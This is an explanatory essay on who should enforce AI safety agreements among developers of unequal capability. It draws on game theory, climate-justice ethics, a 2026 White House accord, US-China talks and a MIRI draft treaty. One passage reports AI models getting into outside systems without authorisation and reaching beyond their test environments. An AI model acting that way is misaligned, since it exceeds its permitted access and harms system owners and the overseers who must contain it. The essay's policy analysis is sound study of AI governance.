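# Who should enforce a shared AI safety agreement when developers are unequal

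## What enforcing an AI safety agreement involves

In an AI safety agreement, the developers of advanced AI systems accept common limits on how they build, test and release those systems. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI and Google, or the states that host and direct them. The limits address dangers that no developer can remove through its own caution, such as AI systems that break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.

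Enforcing an AI safety agreement means finding out what the developers are doing, deciding when one of them has broken the rules, and penalizing the breach. The developers differ sharply in capability (how advanced the systems they can build are), in wealth, and in how much danger they add. People therefore disagree about whether the most capable developers should do most of the enforcing, whether all of them should share it in some other proportion, or whether an outsider should do it.

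### Keeping the rules and making others keep them

A party to an agreement can owe the others a compliance duty, which is to keep the safety rules itself, and an enforcement duty, which is to help make the other parties keep them. It can help with enforcement by watching, reporting, punishing, rewarding or paying for any of these.

Suppose that four developers agree not to release any model with strong hacking skills before an outside tester has examined it. Each developer's compliance duty is to hand over its own models for testing. Enforcement duties arise when one developer suspects that another has skipped the test. The developers need to settle whether the first developer must report its suspicion, whether it must cut off a suspect that rents computing power from it, and who pays the tester.

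Complying with an AI safety agreement and enforcing it are separate duties. A developer can keep every rule while refusing to fund checks on its rivals, or pay generously for inspectors and still cheat. Arguments about one duty also do not apply to the other. Every driver in a city has the same duty to obey the speed limit, but only the police carry radar guns, and richer residents usually pay more of the police budget. Similarly, someone can accept that all developers should follow the same rules without taking a view on who should run the inspections.

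### Six tasks, and who could do them

Enforcement breaks down into at least six jobs.

| Task | What it consists of | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Gathering information on training runs, chip purchases, releases and incidents | The developers themselves, cloud providers, intelligence agencies |
| Verification | Checking by inspection, measurement or records that a party is keeping the rules | Outside auditors, international inspectors |
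| Judging a breach | Deciding whether the facts amount to a violation, and how grave a one | A panel, a court, a vote of the parties |
| Sanctioning | Imposing a cost on a party because it broke the agreement | Governments, chip suppliers, customers, other developers |
| Rewarding | Giving parties that comply something that others do not get | Governments, as buyers and regulators |
| Paying | Funding all of the above | The parties by some formula, or taxpayers |

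No single party has to hold all six. Nuclear arms control already splits them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check what states do with nuclear material, while the UN Security Council imposes sanctions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how a treaty capping the computing power for AI training might one day end, and describes two ways to hold the parties to it until then. The first is sanctions and referral to the Security Council. Under the second, the signatories would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would give every signatory, however small, the power to sanction and also the power to judge, since it could stop its rivals' computers without waiting for a ruling. A party could also abuse its key for commercial advantage.

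Finke hopes such infrastructure will exist but plans for the case where it doesn't. Without it, only minor material pressures would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation matters most where states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain. If this is right, the tasks at the top of the table are more important than punishment, because a state's reputation suffers only when others believe the accusation. Someone has to gather the evidence, check it and reach a finding that outsiders trust before they will believe it.

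*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a different division of the work, based on a public registry of emergency plans. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file statements of what they will do if a given kind of AI accident occurs. A public authority would keep the registry, and an independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and write the auditing standard. Good plans could earn a developer lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. A developer might also post a bond, a sum it would lose if it failed to act when the trigger it declared was met.

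The bond is the cleverest part because nobody has to decide to punish the offender after a breach, since the offender has already posted the money. But a panel still has to rule that the trigger was met, and the bond is worthless if that panel is timid or captured. The other enforcement tasks also depend on one another. Harsh sanctions, for example, do little where verification is poor.

The parts of enforcement also differ in how freely the parties can divide them. The parties can split the funding in any proportion, but not the power to sanction, since only a firm that sells chips can stop selling them. A good rule for dividing the costs may therefore be a bad rule for dividing the rest of the work.

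### Free-riding, twice over

Safety measures that protect everybody invite free-riding, in which a developer enjoys the safety that others' restraint provides without exercising restraint itself. Mengesha describes this well-known problem in the case of the capacity to withstand AI accidents. The benefits spread across many parties, but the burden falls on those who slow their development, narrow their releases or keep emergency teams on standby. Each developer therefore does best if only the others bear that burden.

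Developers worry about losing ground to less careful competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. This protects a careful company's position, but it also means that one developer's lapse can lead another to relax its safeguards.

In an example with invented numbers, four developers of equal size agree to restrain themselves. Each developer that does so gives up 3 units of profit and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the four, itself included. If all four comply, each gains 4 and gives up 3, ending with 1. If none complies, each ends with 0. But a developer that breaks the agreement while the other three comply gains 3 units of safety and gives up nothing. Without enforcement, all four have reason to break the agreement,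 and all end with 0.

Developers can also enforce the agreement. Each one that does spends 0.5 on inspectors and analysts, whether or not anyone cheats, and imposes a penalty of 1 on any other developer that breaks the rules. The table shows one developer's result, depending on what the other three do.

| What this developer does | The other three comply and enforce | The other three comply but do not enforce | The other three break the rules |
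|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Complies, does not enforce | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Complies and enforces | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Enforcement works in the first column. A developer that breaks the rules gets 3 units of safety but loses them to three sanctions, so it would rather comply. Yet a developer does best in that column by complying and leaving enforcement to the others. This is second-order free-riding, and it is harder to condemn than ordinary free-riding because the developer has broken no safety rule.

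Developers that comply but stop enforcing can still bring the agreement down. When one of the four stops, each of the remaining three faces only two possible punishers, and breaking the rules gives it the same payoff as complying without enforcing. When a second stops, each of the last two enforcers faces a single punisher and would get 2 by breaking the rules but only 1 by complying without enforcing. Compliance then starts to break down, moving the group towards the outcome in which everyone gets 0. All four would have been better off if they had kept enforcing, since each would have got 0.5.

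Enforcement is itself a shared good, as is the safety it protects. If one developer pays for inspectors who catch a dangerous training run, developers that paid nothing are just as safe. The enforcer may also bear other losses alone, because the offender can retaliate or because the enforcer loses sales to it.

The table makes two simplifications that matter later. First, it holds the other developers' conduct fixed, but a developer has a reason to keep contributing to enforcement if it knows the whole arrangement will collapse without it. Game theorists study a related case called the volunteer's dilemma, in which one party's effort would be enough for everyone and each waits for another to act. Second, the table treats enforcement purely as a burden, but companies competing for the same customers might benefit from exposing each other's breaches. That would ease the shortage of informers,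 though an accusation from a competitor is easy to dismiss.

Uncertainty makes these problems worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to invest jointly to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, investment collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI developers know far less about their own thresholds than the four in the table know about their payoffs.

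### What there is to enforce

The agreements that leading AI companies have signed consist almost entirely of compliance duties. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

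Their most prominent successor is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which US President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine listed the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord followed a run of accidents at some of the same companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

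The text fits on a page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprinted the wording of its four "layers of controls and audits", which each company is to set up for itself:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
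2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

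The accord covers only some of the six tasks. Each company does its own monitoring and the first round of verification. An outside auditor does a second round, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for neither a common auditor appointed by the government nor a single method of testing. A committee of the company's own board is responsible for judgment. The accord provides no sanctions or rewards, and nobody has the job of acting against a signatory that ignores it. Even defining a breach would be hard, because the signatories, unlike the Seoul companies, haven't promised to stop at a threshold, even one they choose themselves. A company can meet the accord's terms even if the auditor it hires is lenient and its committee is inattentive.

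Trump described the accord in two ways that imply different duties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters about the companies, "They're going to be policing each other," which would mean mutual enforcement duties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said AI firms should police themselves. The accord's text supports only the second description. Its governing sentence, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and no signatory has to watch, report or punish another.

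Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and its membership is narrow. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work.

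The government then took on coordination rather than enforcement. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Its task is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report is due at the start of February 2027. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and settled some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee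 meet by then to review compliance.

These dates modestly improve oversight. The White House and the press can now do some basic monitoring, because a missed deadline is easier to see than a breach of a vague promise of robust controls. But none of the dates had arrived by the time of the meeting, and the White House set no consequence for missing them.

There is even less enforcement between states. Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.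 Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides had yet to settle the details of that channel when Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and on the same trip Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

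An incident channel would help with monitoring, provided that each government reports its own accidents honestly. An unwritten understanding is very hard to enforce, since the parties can later disagree about what they agreed. A government that punished the other over AI would also put their other agreements at risk. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists what the two governments had arranged at their earlier meetings that year, including a framework for $30bn of tariff reductions and a trade truce running to 10 January 2027. Every other country would share in the added safety without taking that risk.

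### How unequal the developers are

Finke estimates that American AI models are around seven months ahead of China's, the next closest, and assumes the trend will continue. The figure compares the best models of the two countries, so it does not measure differences among companies within each.

A seven-month lead is real but can be lost quickly. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one takes twelve. On that basis, Finke imagines a country well behind the leaders that acquires enough chips for a training run at a treaty's limit. That country would be on roughly equal footing with the leading signatories, with only the buildings left to put up. An agreement that assigns enforcement duties by rank would need a way to reassign them, because the ranking should be expected to change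 within a year or so.

The size of the lead also affects what the leading state wants from an agreement. Finke argues that if this state cares most about reducing risk, a larger lead leaves more room for rules that track the true level of danger, even when others find those rules hard to verify.

Capability is also a poor guide to leverage, meaning a party's power to penalize another party or withhold a benefit from it. The US government restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, as VOA reports. This leverage comes from control over the hardware supply. Among the accord's signatories, Nvidia has leverage over every developer that buys its chips, regardless of how Nvidia's own models rank.

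### Four developers and a bill

The four developers and figures below are invented to provide fixed numbers for comparing ways of dividing the work. Developer A is the largest and builds the most capable systems. Each developer's risk score is its share, out of 100, of the total danger the four create.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60bn | 40 |
| B | $25bn | 30 |
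| C | $10bn | 10 |
| D | $5bn | 20 |

D is the awkward case because it earns half as much as C but creates twice the risk, as a small company might if it released powerful models with few safeguards. Real risk scores would be far harder to obtain than revenue figures, and D would dispute its own score.

Monitoring and verifying the four developers, judging disputes, and running the sanctions and rewards costs $100m a year. The group can easily afford this, since it is 0.1% of their combined revenue. A single member paying the whole bill would spend about 0.17% of its revenue if it were A and 2% if it were D.

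There are four main positions on who should enforce the agreement. The first is that the most capable developers should do most of the enforcement, on the ability principle that burdens belong to those best able to carry them. The second is that each developer should enforce in proportion to the risk it creates, on the contribution principle that burdens belong to those who cause the problem. The third is that all developers, whatever their size, should have equal duties to monitor and sanction one another. The fourth is that a body that develops no AI should enforce the agreement. The accord does this in a small way with its independent auditors, though such a body would still need someone to pay the $100m.

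## The case for giving the most capable developers the largest duties

Most people already accept the ability principle in ordinary life. People who earn more pay more income tax, and when a swimmer gets into trouble, everyone on the beach expects the strongest swimmer to help. Under this principle, Developer A in the four-developer example should pay most of the bill and do most of the work of watching and sanctioning the others.

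Paying and sanctioning call for different abilities, though: money for the first and leverage for the second.

### Who pays and who acts

The simplest way to apply the principle is to split the $100m bill in proportion to revenue. A harsher version exempts each developer's first $5bn of revenue and splits the bill in proportion to the rest.

| Developer | Revenue | Share of the bill by revenue | Share with the first $5bn exempt |
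|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60bn | $60m | $68.75m |
| B | $25bn | $25m | $25m |
| C | $10bn | $10m | $6.25m |
| D | $5bn | $5m | $0 |

Under the plain revenue rule, every developer pays 0.1% of its revenue, so A pays the most dollars but makes no greater sacrifice relative to its size. The exemption increases A's burden relative to its size, on the reasoning that each dollar matters more to a small company. Philosophers of climate change defend similar exemptions, but their reasons don't apply to D. *Climate Change Burden Sharing* (McLaughlin 2019) exempts the emissions that poor people need for subsistence, and a company with $5bn in revenue has no comparable claim.

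The revenue rule also doesn't specify which revenue counts. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so its bill would depend heavily on whether the rule covered the whole company or only its AI business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes a similar dispute between isolationists, who treat the ethics of climate change separately from other issues, and integrationists, who treat it together with poverty, trade and development. An integrationist would count all of Google's income. That seems right for funding, since advertising income can pay for inspectors just as well as AI income can. But the richest companies would then pay the most, and they may not build the most capable AI.

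Relying on A is also more efficient. Suppose D breaks the agreement and another developer has to stop doing business with it. The lost business would cost A $40m and B or C $50m, on top of the $100m running cost, so giving A the job would save $10m. The loss would also hurt A least, at about 0.07% of its revenue, compared with 0.2% for B and 0.5% for C.

This argument favors whichever developer can sanction D at the lowest cost, so A's capability matters only if it lowers that cost. If C were D's main supplier and could cut it off for $30m, C would be the efficient choice, even though the loss would take 0.3% of its revenue. C could then act and A could repay most of the loss. If A sanctioned D instead, at a cost of $40m, the three compliant developers could split that sum by revenue, with A paying about $25.3m, B $10.5m and C $4.2m. The group would therefore do well to use efficiency to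 decide who acts and the ability principle to decide who pays.

### Why power might bring duties

Even if A can enforce the agreement most easily, it doesn't follow that A has a duty to. The ability principle needs a moral argument for that duty, and climate ethics has a well-developed one. *Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (2014), by the political philosopher Simon Caney, distinguishes two approaches. One starts from how to share the burden fairly, so an agent that has done its fair share has done its duty. The other starts from the harm and works back to what would prevent it.

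Starting from the harm leads to two levels of responsibility. First-order responsibilities are duties to act, for example by cutting one's own emissions. Second-order responsibilities are duties to make others act. They correspond to what an AI agreement would divide into compliance duties and enforcement duties. The argument that ties the second level to power runs roughly as follows:

1. Climate change threatens people with grave harm, and they have a claim to protection from it.
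2. Protecting them requires many agents to meet first-order responsibilities.
3. Many agents won't do so unless someone compels them, rewards them or makes it easier for them.
4. Some agents have the power to do these things.
5. Those agents therefore have a responsibility to use that power.

The last step is the contested one. Someone who thinks only about fair shares will object that the powerful agent has already done its part. The reply is that the victims are still in danger and are still owed protection, even if some of those who owe it have done their share.

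*The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney, 2016) lists six ways to respond when others fail to do their part. An agent can settle for a weaker target, take on the defaulters' share, or accept policies that unfairly burden third parties. It can let victims impose burdens on the defaulters, compromise on other moral ideals such as protecting wild places, or change the incentives so that fewer agents default in future.

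Taking on the defaulters' share works much less well for AI. When one country emits an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, another can cut an extra tonne and the atmosphere ends up the same. If D releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, A can't make up for it by testing its own models twice. A can offset only some dangers, for instance by using its models to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. An AI agreement therefore has to rely more on changing incentives through enforcement. In this respect the argument from power is stronger for AI than for the climate.

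In other respects it is weaker. Governments can tax and regulate polluters, but A has no authority over D. If A, B and C agreed to stop dealing with D, they might also break competition law. The argument therefore fits states better than companies. A also competes with D for customers and gains if D has to withdraw a product, so it has a motive to find D guilty. A government that presses another to burn less coal usually has less to gain from the other's failure.

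The argument also assigns duties by leverage rather than capability, so it applies more readily to a chipmaker than to a laboratory that has the world's best model but little influence over its rivals. Caney argues more generally that duties depend on the agent's situation, and that no single response to others' failures is right for everyone. A wealthy American might reasonably have to cut emissions further when others fail to do their share, but asking this of a Bangladeshi villager would be implausible.

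### Common but differentiated responsibilities

International climate law already divides duties partly by ability. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. This means that every country has to help with a shared problem, but they don't all have to do the same thing.

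The phrase leaves open whether rich countries should do more because they have emitted more, because they can afford more, or both. Page's *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens* places the principle at the heart of climate law. Page argues that contribution alone can't fully explain the principle, although charging countries for what they contributed to the problem seems at first a powerful interpretation of it. The words "respective capabilities" refer to ability rather than contribution. Academic proposals often use both measures. *Climate Justice Beyond Burden Sharing* describes schemes that assign larger shares of the cost to states with higher emissions, higher income per head, or both, taking income as a sign of capability.

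Rich countries that have also polluted heavily rank near the top on both measures, so negotiators could adopt the phrase without choosing between the measures. For AI developers, the two measures may produce different rankings. A would owe the most on either measure, but D would owe less than C by revenue and more than C by risk.

The history of the principle also shows the risk of dividing duties too sharply. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for developed countries but not for China, India and other developing countries. US senators had already objected to any treaty built that way, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets every country set its own contribution and, as Caney points out, does not allocate responsibilities at all. Negotiators kept nearly every country in the agreement by largely giving up on deciding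 what each one owed.

Kyoto's sharpest differences were in compliance duties, since some countries had to limit emissions and others did not. The 1992 convention's reporting rules are less famous but closer to enforcement. Every country has to report its emissions, and the richest countries have to pay the agreed full cost of that reporting for developing countries. An AI agreement could copy this by having A pay for D's audits. But the convention gave rich countries no right to punish poor ones, so the precedent supports unequal funding of monitoring much better than unequal power to sanction.

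The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, starts from the same inequality in its proposal for AI governance, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The group behind it, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, says that differences in countries' development and capacity to govern hinder cooperation. It calls for clearer responsibilities and equal opportunities to develop and use AI, within a system centred on the United Nations. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI company MiniMax.

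The group describes export controls, one of the main tools that leading states have, as an attempt to gain strategic advantage, and argues that this zero-sum approach makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Many states could therefore accept that leading states should pay more and still refuse to let them enforce an agreement by withholding technology.

### A treaty draft with the leaders in charge

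*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft treaty that puts the leading powers in charge, and it relies heavily on withholding technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building it until it is safe to do so.

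The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Parties may not conduct or allow a new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a declared and monitored facility. These limits apply to every party, so the leaders' special role is in enforcement.

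Scher and colleagues defend that position mainly on practical grounds. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. No halt can work without the two leading countries, and their economic weight would help bring in almost everyone else. Having few decision-makers should also make the agreement easier to change as the technology develops. Caney raises a similar trade-off about climate talks, asking whether including fewer countries would be acceptable if that got more done.

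An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to consent before it acted. It could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, setting verification methods and proposing changes to the limits. The Council would appoint the head of this body and could recall them, and either Council member could veto the body's decisions. Other states could suggest amendments, but these would take effect only once the Council's members agreed.

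Every party has to register its large chip clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and accept continuous checks on how it uses the chips. A training run in the range that needs approval can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site consent in writing. The rule also binds the United States and China, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American run. A British run would need both countries' consent, but Britain would have no say over theirs. The two countries would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and each would run its own verification effort. The technical body has to give both of them everything it learns, unfiltered.

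The other parties have fewer powers. Any of them may ask for an inspection of a suspected site, but the inspection goes ahead only if both Council members agree, so either leader can block an inspection of its own territory. Once the Council calls for one, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Any party may also accuse another of a breach. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can take the case to the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

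Penalties would normally escalate, starting with diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or in an emergency, states may turn to what Article XII calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take these actions, whether or not the target has joined the agreement. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must publicly declare what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other parties agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action. Scher and colleagues include force because sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

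The table shows how the enforcement work falls on the two leaders and on everyone else.

| Task | The United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and verification | Must run independent verification efforts and supply inspectors; must accept checks at home | Must accept checks, register chips and protect whistleblowers |
| Watching states outside the agreement | Encouraged, with no obligation | Encouraged, with no obligation |
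| Judging a breach | Decide jointly on the Council | May complain and request inspections |
| Sanctioning | May use sanctions, and force as a last resort | May use sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Withholding chips from outsiders | Must do so unless the technical body authorises a sale | Must do so unless the technical body authorises a sale |
| Paying | Must fund the regular budget | Pay nothing towards the regular budget |

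The leaders' extra duties are mostly to verify and to pay. They get far more power than anyone else, but neither has a duty to punish a breach, even if the Council finds one and calls for sanctions. Scher and colleagues also chose not to oblige anyone to spy on suspected projects, because they think the danger gives every state a strong enough reason to do so. That assumes states won't free-ride on one another's spying.

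The main compulsory penalty generally bars parties from selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states that haven't joined. This would fall hardest on whoever sells these products. In a companion post, MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the two leaders, because they control crucial links in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

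Fewer parties pay under the draft than under the revenue rule. Only Council members fund the regular budget, in proportions they set themselves. If A and B formed the Council in the four-developer example and divided the $100m by revenue, A would pay about $70.6m, B about $29.4m, and C and D nothing. MIRI's reason is that monitoring costs the most early on, when few states have joined and many outsiders need watching. Small countries would find it expensive relative to their economies and have less intelligence infrastructure of their own. If the founders do that work first, others can join more cheaply.

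Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they sketch a path towards it in stages. In the second stage, American and Chinese officials set up secure lines of communication, and binding limits on training come later. The United States and China have been discussing a channel for reporting AI incidents, which resembles part of that second stage.

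### Does the rule penalise success?

A company might complain that it built better products, attracted more customers and now has to pay for everyone's inspectors. Duties that rise with success could discourage the work that leads to it.

This argument about incentives is weak where the duty is only to pay. If A earned another $1bn while the other three developers' revenue stayed the same, its share of the $100m bill would rise by about $0.4m, or 0.04% of the extra revenue, which would not deter any company from earning it.

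The worry is more serious when duties depend on capability, because a developer that has to do more once its model passes a certain test has a reason to make the model look weaker than it is. Revenue is harder to disguise, since accountants and tax authorities already examine it. This is a reason to charge developers according to their revenue and assign the other work according to their leverage. Developer A could also lose customers to its rivals by sanctioning, which is a good reason for the group to share A's losses.

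The revenue rule can also be criticized as unfair, because C pays $10m and D pays $5m although D creates more of the risk. Climate philosophers face the same problem. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, defends a mix of charging polluters and charging those able to pay. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, replies that this leaves the poor with very limited duties even for costs they create, and so may encourage them to emit more. D's smaller payment could likewise encourage it to release risky models.

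McLaughlin would keep ability to pay as the main rule but let a group depart from it in special cases where it treats someone unfairly, provided that the total contribution doesn't fall short. On these terms, the developers could move $5m of C's bill to D. If D refused to pay, though, the inspectors would still need the money, and the group would have to turn back to those that can supply it.

Enforcement can also benefit the leading developers. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China pay for the regular budget, but they also get to veto rules, have inspectors at other countries' data centres and see all the information that the technical body collects. Many governments would willingly pay for those powers. Smaller developers have more reason than the leaders to object, on the grounds that the leaders are buying control over their competitors.

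### Does being able to act create a duty?

A's ability to sanction D doesn't seem to show that A must do it. Similarly, the strongest swimmer on a beach may be a tourist, but the lifeguard has to attempt a rescue because that is the lifeguard's job.

One reply is that most people would blame the tourist for staying on the sand if there were no lifeguard and the sea were calm. Caney's argument is similar, since it rests on the gravity of the harm and the power to prevent it. Such a duty weakens as the burdens and risks of acting grow. It seems fair to expect A to lose $40m, or 0.07% of its revenue, to stop a dangerous release. Attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war, and no plausible duty of rescue requires taking that risk. The argument from ability is therefore strongest for funding, monitoring and modest sanctions, and weakest for the drastic steps that the MIRI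 draft allows but does not require.

Another reply is that somebody has to be given the job, and ability is a good reason to choose one candidate over another. *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* uses principles from political theory to identify who might take on necessary tasks that nobody is clearly responsible for, with climate change as its example. On this view, the group should offer A the larger role because of its ability, and A's signature makes the role binding. Similarly, employers choose strong swimmers as lifeguards, and the swimmers take on the duties by accepting the job.

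But an agreement can't create duties for a capable developer that refuses to sign. Only the argument about rescue applies to that developer, and nobody can enforce it by contract. A group that wants A's help therefore has to make the role attractive enough for A to accept. This may explain why Scher and colleagues give the two leaders so much control as well as asking them to pay.

A third reply is that the most capable developers usually helped to create the danger, so they aren't like an innocent tourist. McLaughlin argues in the climate case that ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility. That works reasonably well for A and B, which together create 70% of the risk, but badly for C and D. If the case for larger duties rests mainly on this reply, the developers might do better to measure the risk each creates and charge for it directly.

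None of these replies gives A authority to decide whether D has broken the rules. A tourist who can swim has a reason to help someone who is drowning, but swimming well doesn't qualify the tourist to judge who pushed that person in. The ability principle can justify asking A to pay more, and to act once someone else has established a breach, but it doesn't justify letting A judge a competitor.

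## The case for sharing enforcement by the risk each developer creates

The revenue rule charges D little for the danger it creates. The contribution principle would instead split the $100m bill by risk score.

| Developer | Share of the bill by revenue | Share of the bill by risk | Risk share as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60m | $40m | 0.07% |
| B | $25m | $30m | 0.12% |
| C | $10m | $10m | 0.10% |
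| D | $5m | $20m | 0.40% |

D's bill quadruples and A's falls by a third, while C pays $10m under either rule. D now gives up a larger share of its revenue than anyone else, but it can lower its payment by taking more care, whereas under the revenue rule it could do that only by selling less.

### From polluters to developers

In environmental policy, this idea is called the polluter-pays principle. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended it in 1972 and 1974, and the European Union based a directive on it in 2004. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, Caney (2005) distinguishes two versions. Under the narrow version, an agent whose action causes a particular harm pays for that harm. Under the broad version, agents who jointly cause a harm each pay in proportion to their contribution. The EU directive accepts only the narrow version, which doesn't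 work for climate change because nobody can trace a given flood to a given power station.

An AI agreement needs both the narrow and the broad version. If criminals use D's model to shut down a power grid, investigators may be able to trace the harm to D, in which case D pays under the narrow version. But the group employs inspectors because any of the four developers might cause a disaster, including those that never do, so only the broad version can divide the cost of the inspectors.

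### What the principle leaves out

Caney would apply the polluter-pays principle to recent and future emissions, but argues that it can't stand alone, partly because it doesn't fully cover past emissions. Dead polluters can't pay, and it seems harsh to charge people who couldn't have known that burning coal would warm the planet. These gaps matter less for AI, because the companies are mostly young and their leaders have warned of the dangers themselves.

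A more important gap is that someone has to decide what a fair share is, since a polluter owes payment for exceeding it. Suppose the agreement lets every developer create 10 points of risk free of charge. A then has 30 chargeable points, B has 20, C has none and D has 10. A would pay $50m of the bill, B $33.3m and D $16.7m, while C's bill would fall from $10m to zero even though the risk scores haven't changed.

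The principle also doesn't cover what to do when a polluter refuses to pay. Caney falls back on the ability principle here and leaves the problem to the most advantaged. This gap is serious for an AI agreement, because enforcement is largely about dealing with parties that don't do what they owe. Under the contribution principle, D owes $20m, but it is unclear who should collect it. Dividing the power to sanction by risk would be perverse, since D would get a fifth of that power because it is dangerous. The principle is therefore much better for dividing costs than for choosing who judges or punishes.

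Poor polluters raise a further difficulty. Caney's later mix of principles excuses anyone who would fall below a decent standard of living if they had to pay. Knight worries that this encourages pollution, and gives the example of a poor person who heats a home with coal because it is slightly cheaper than clean energy. Under Caney's principles, that person owes nothing for the extra pollution, even though avoiding it would cost very little.

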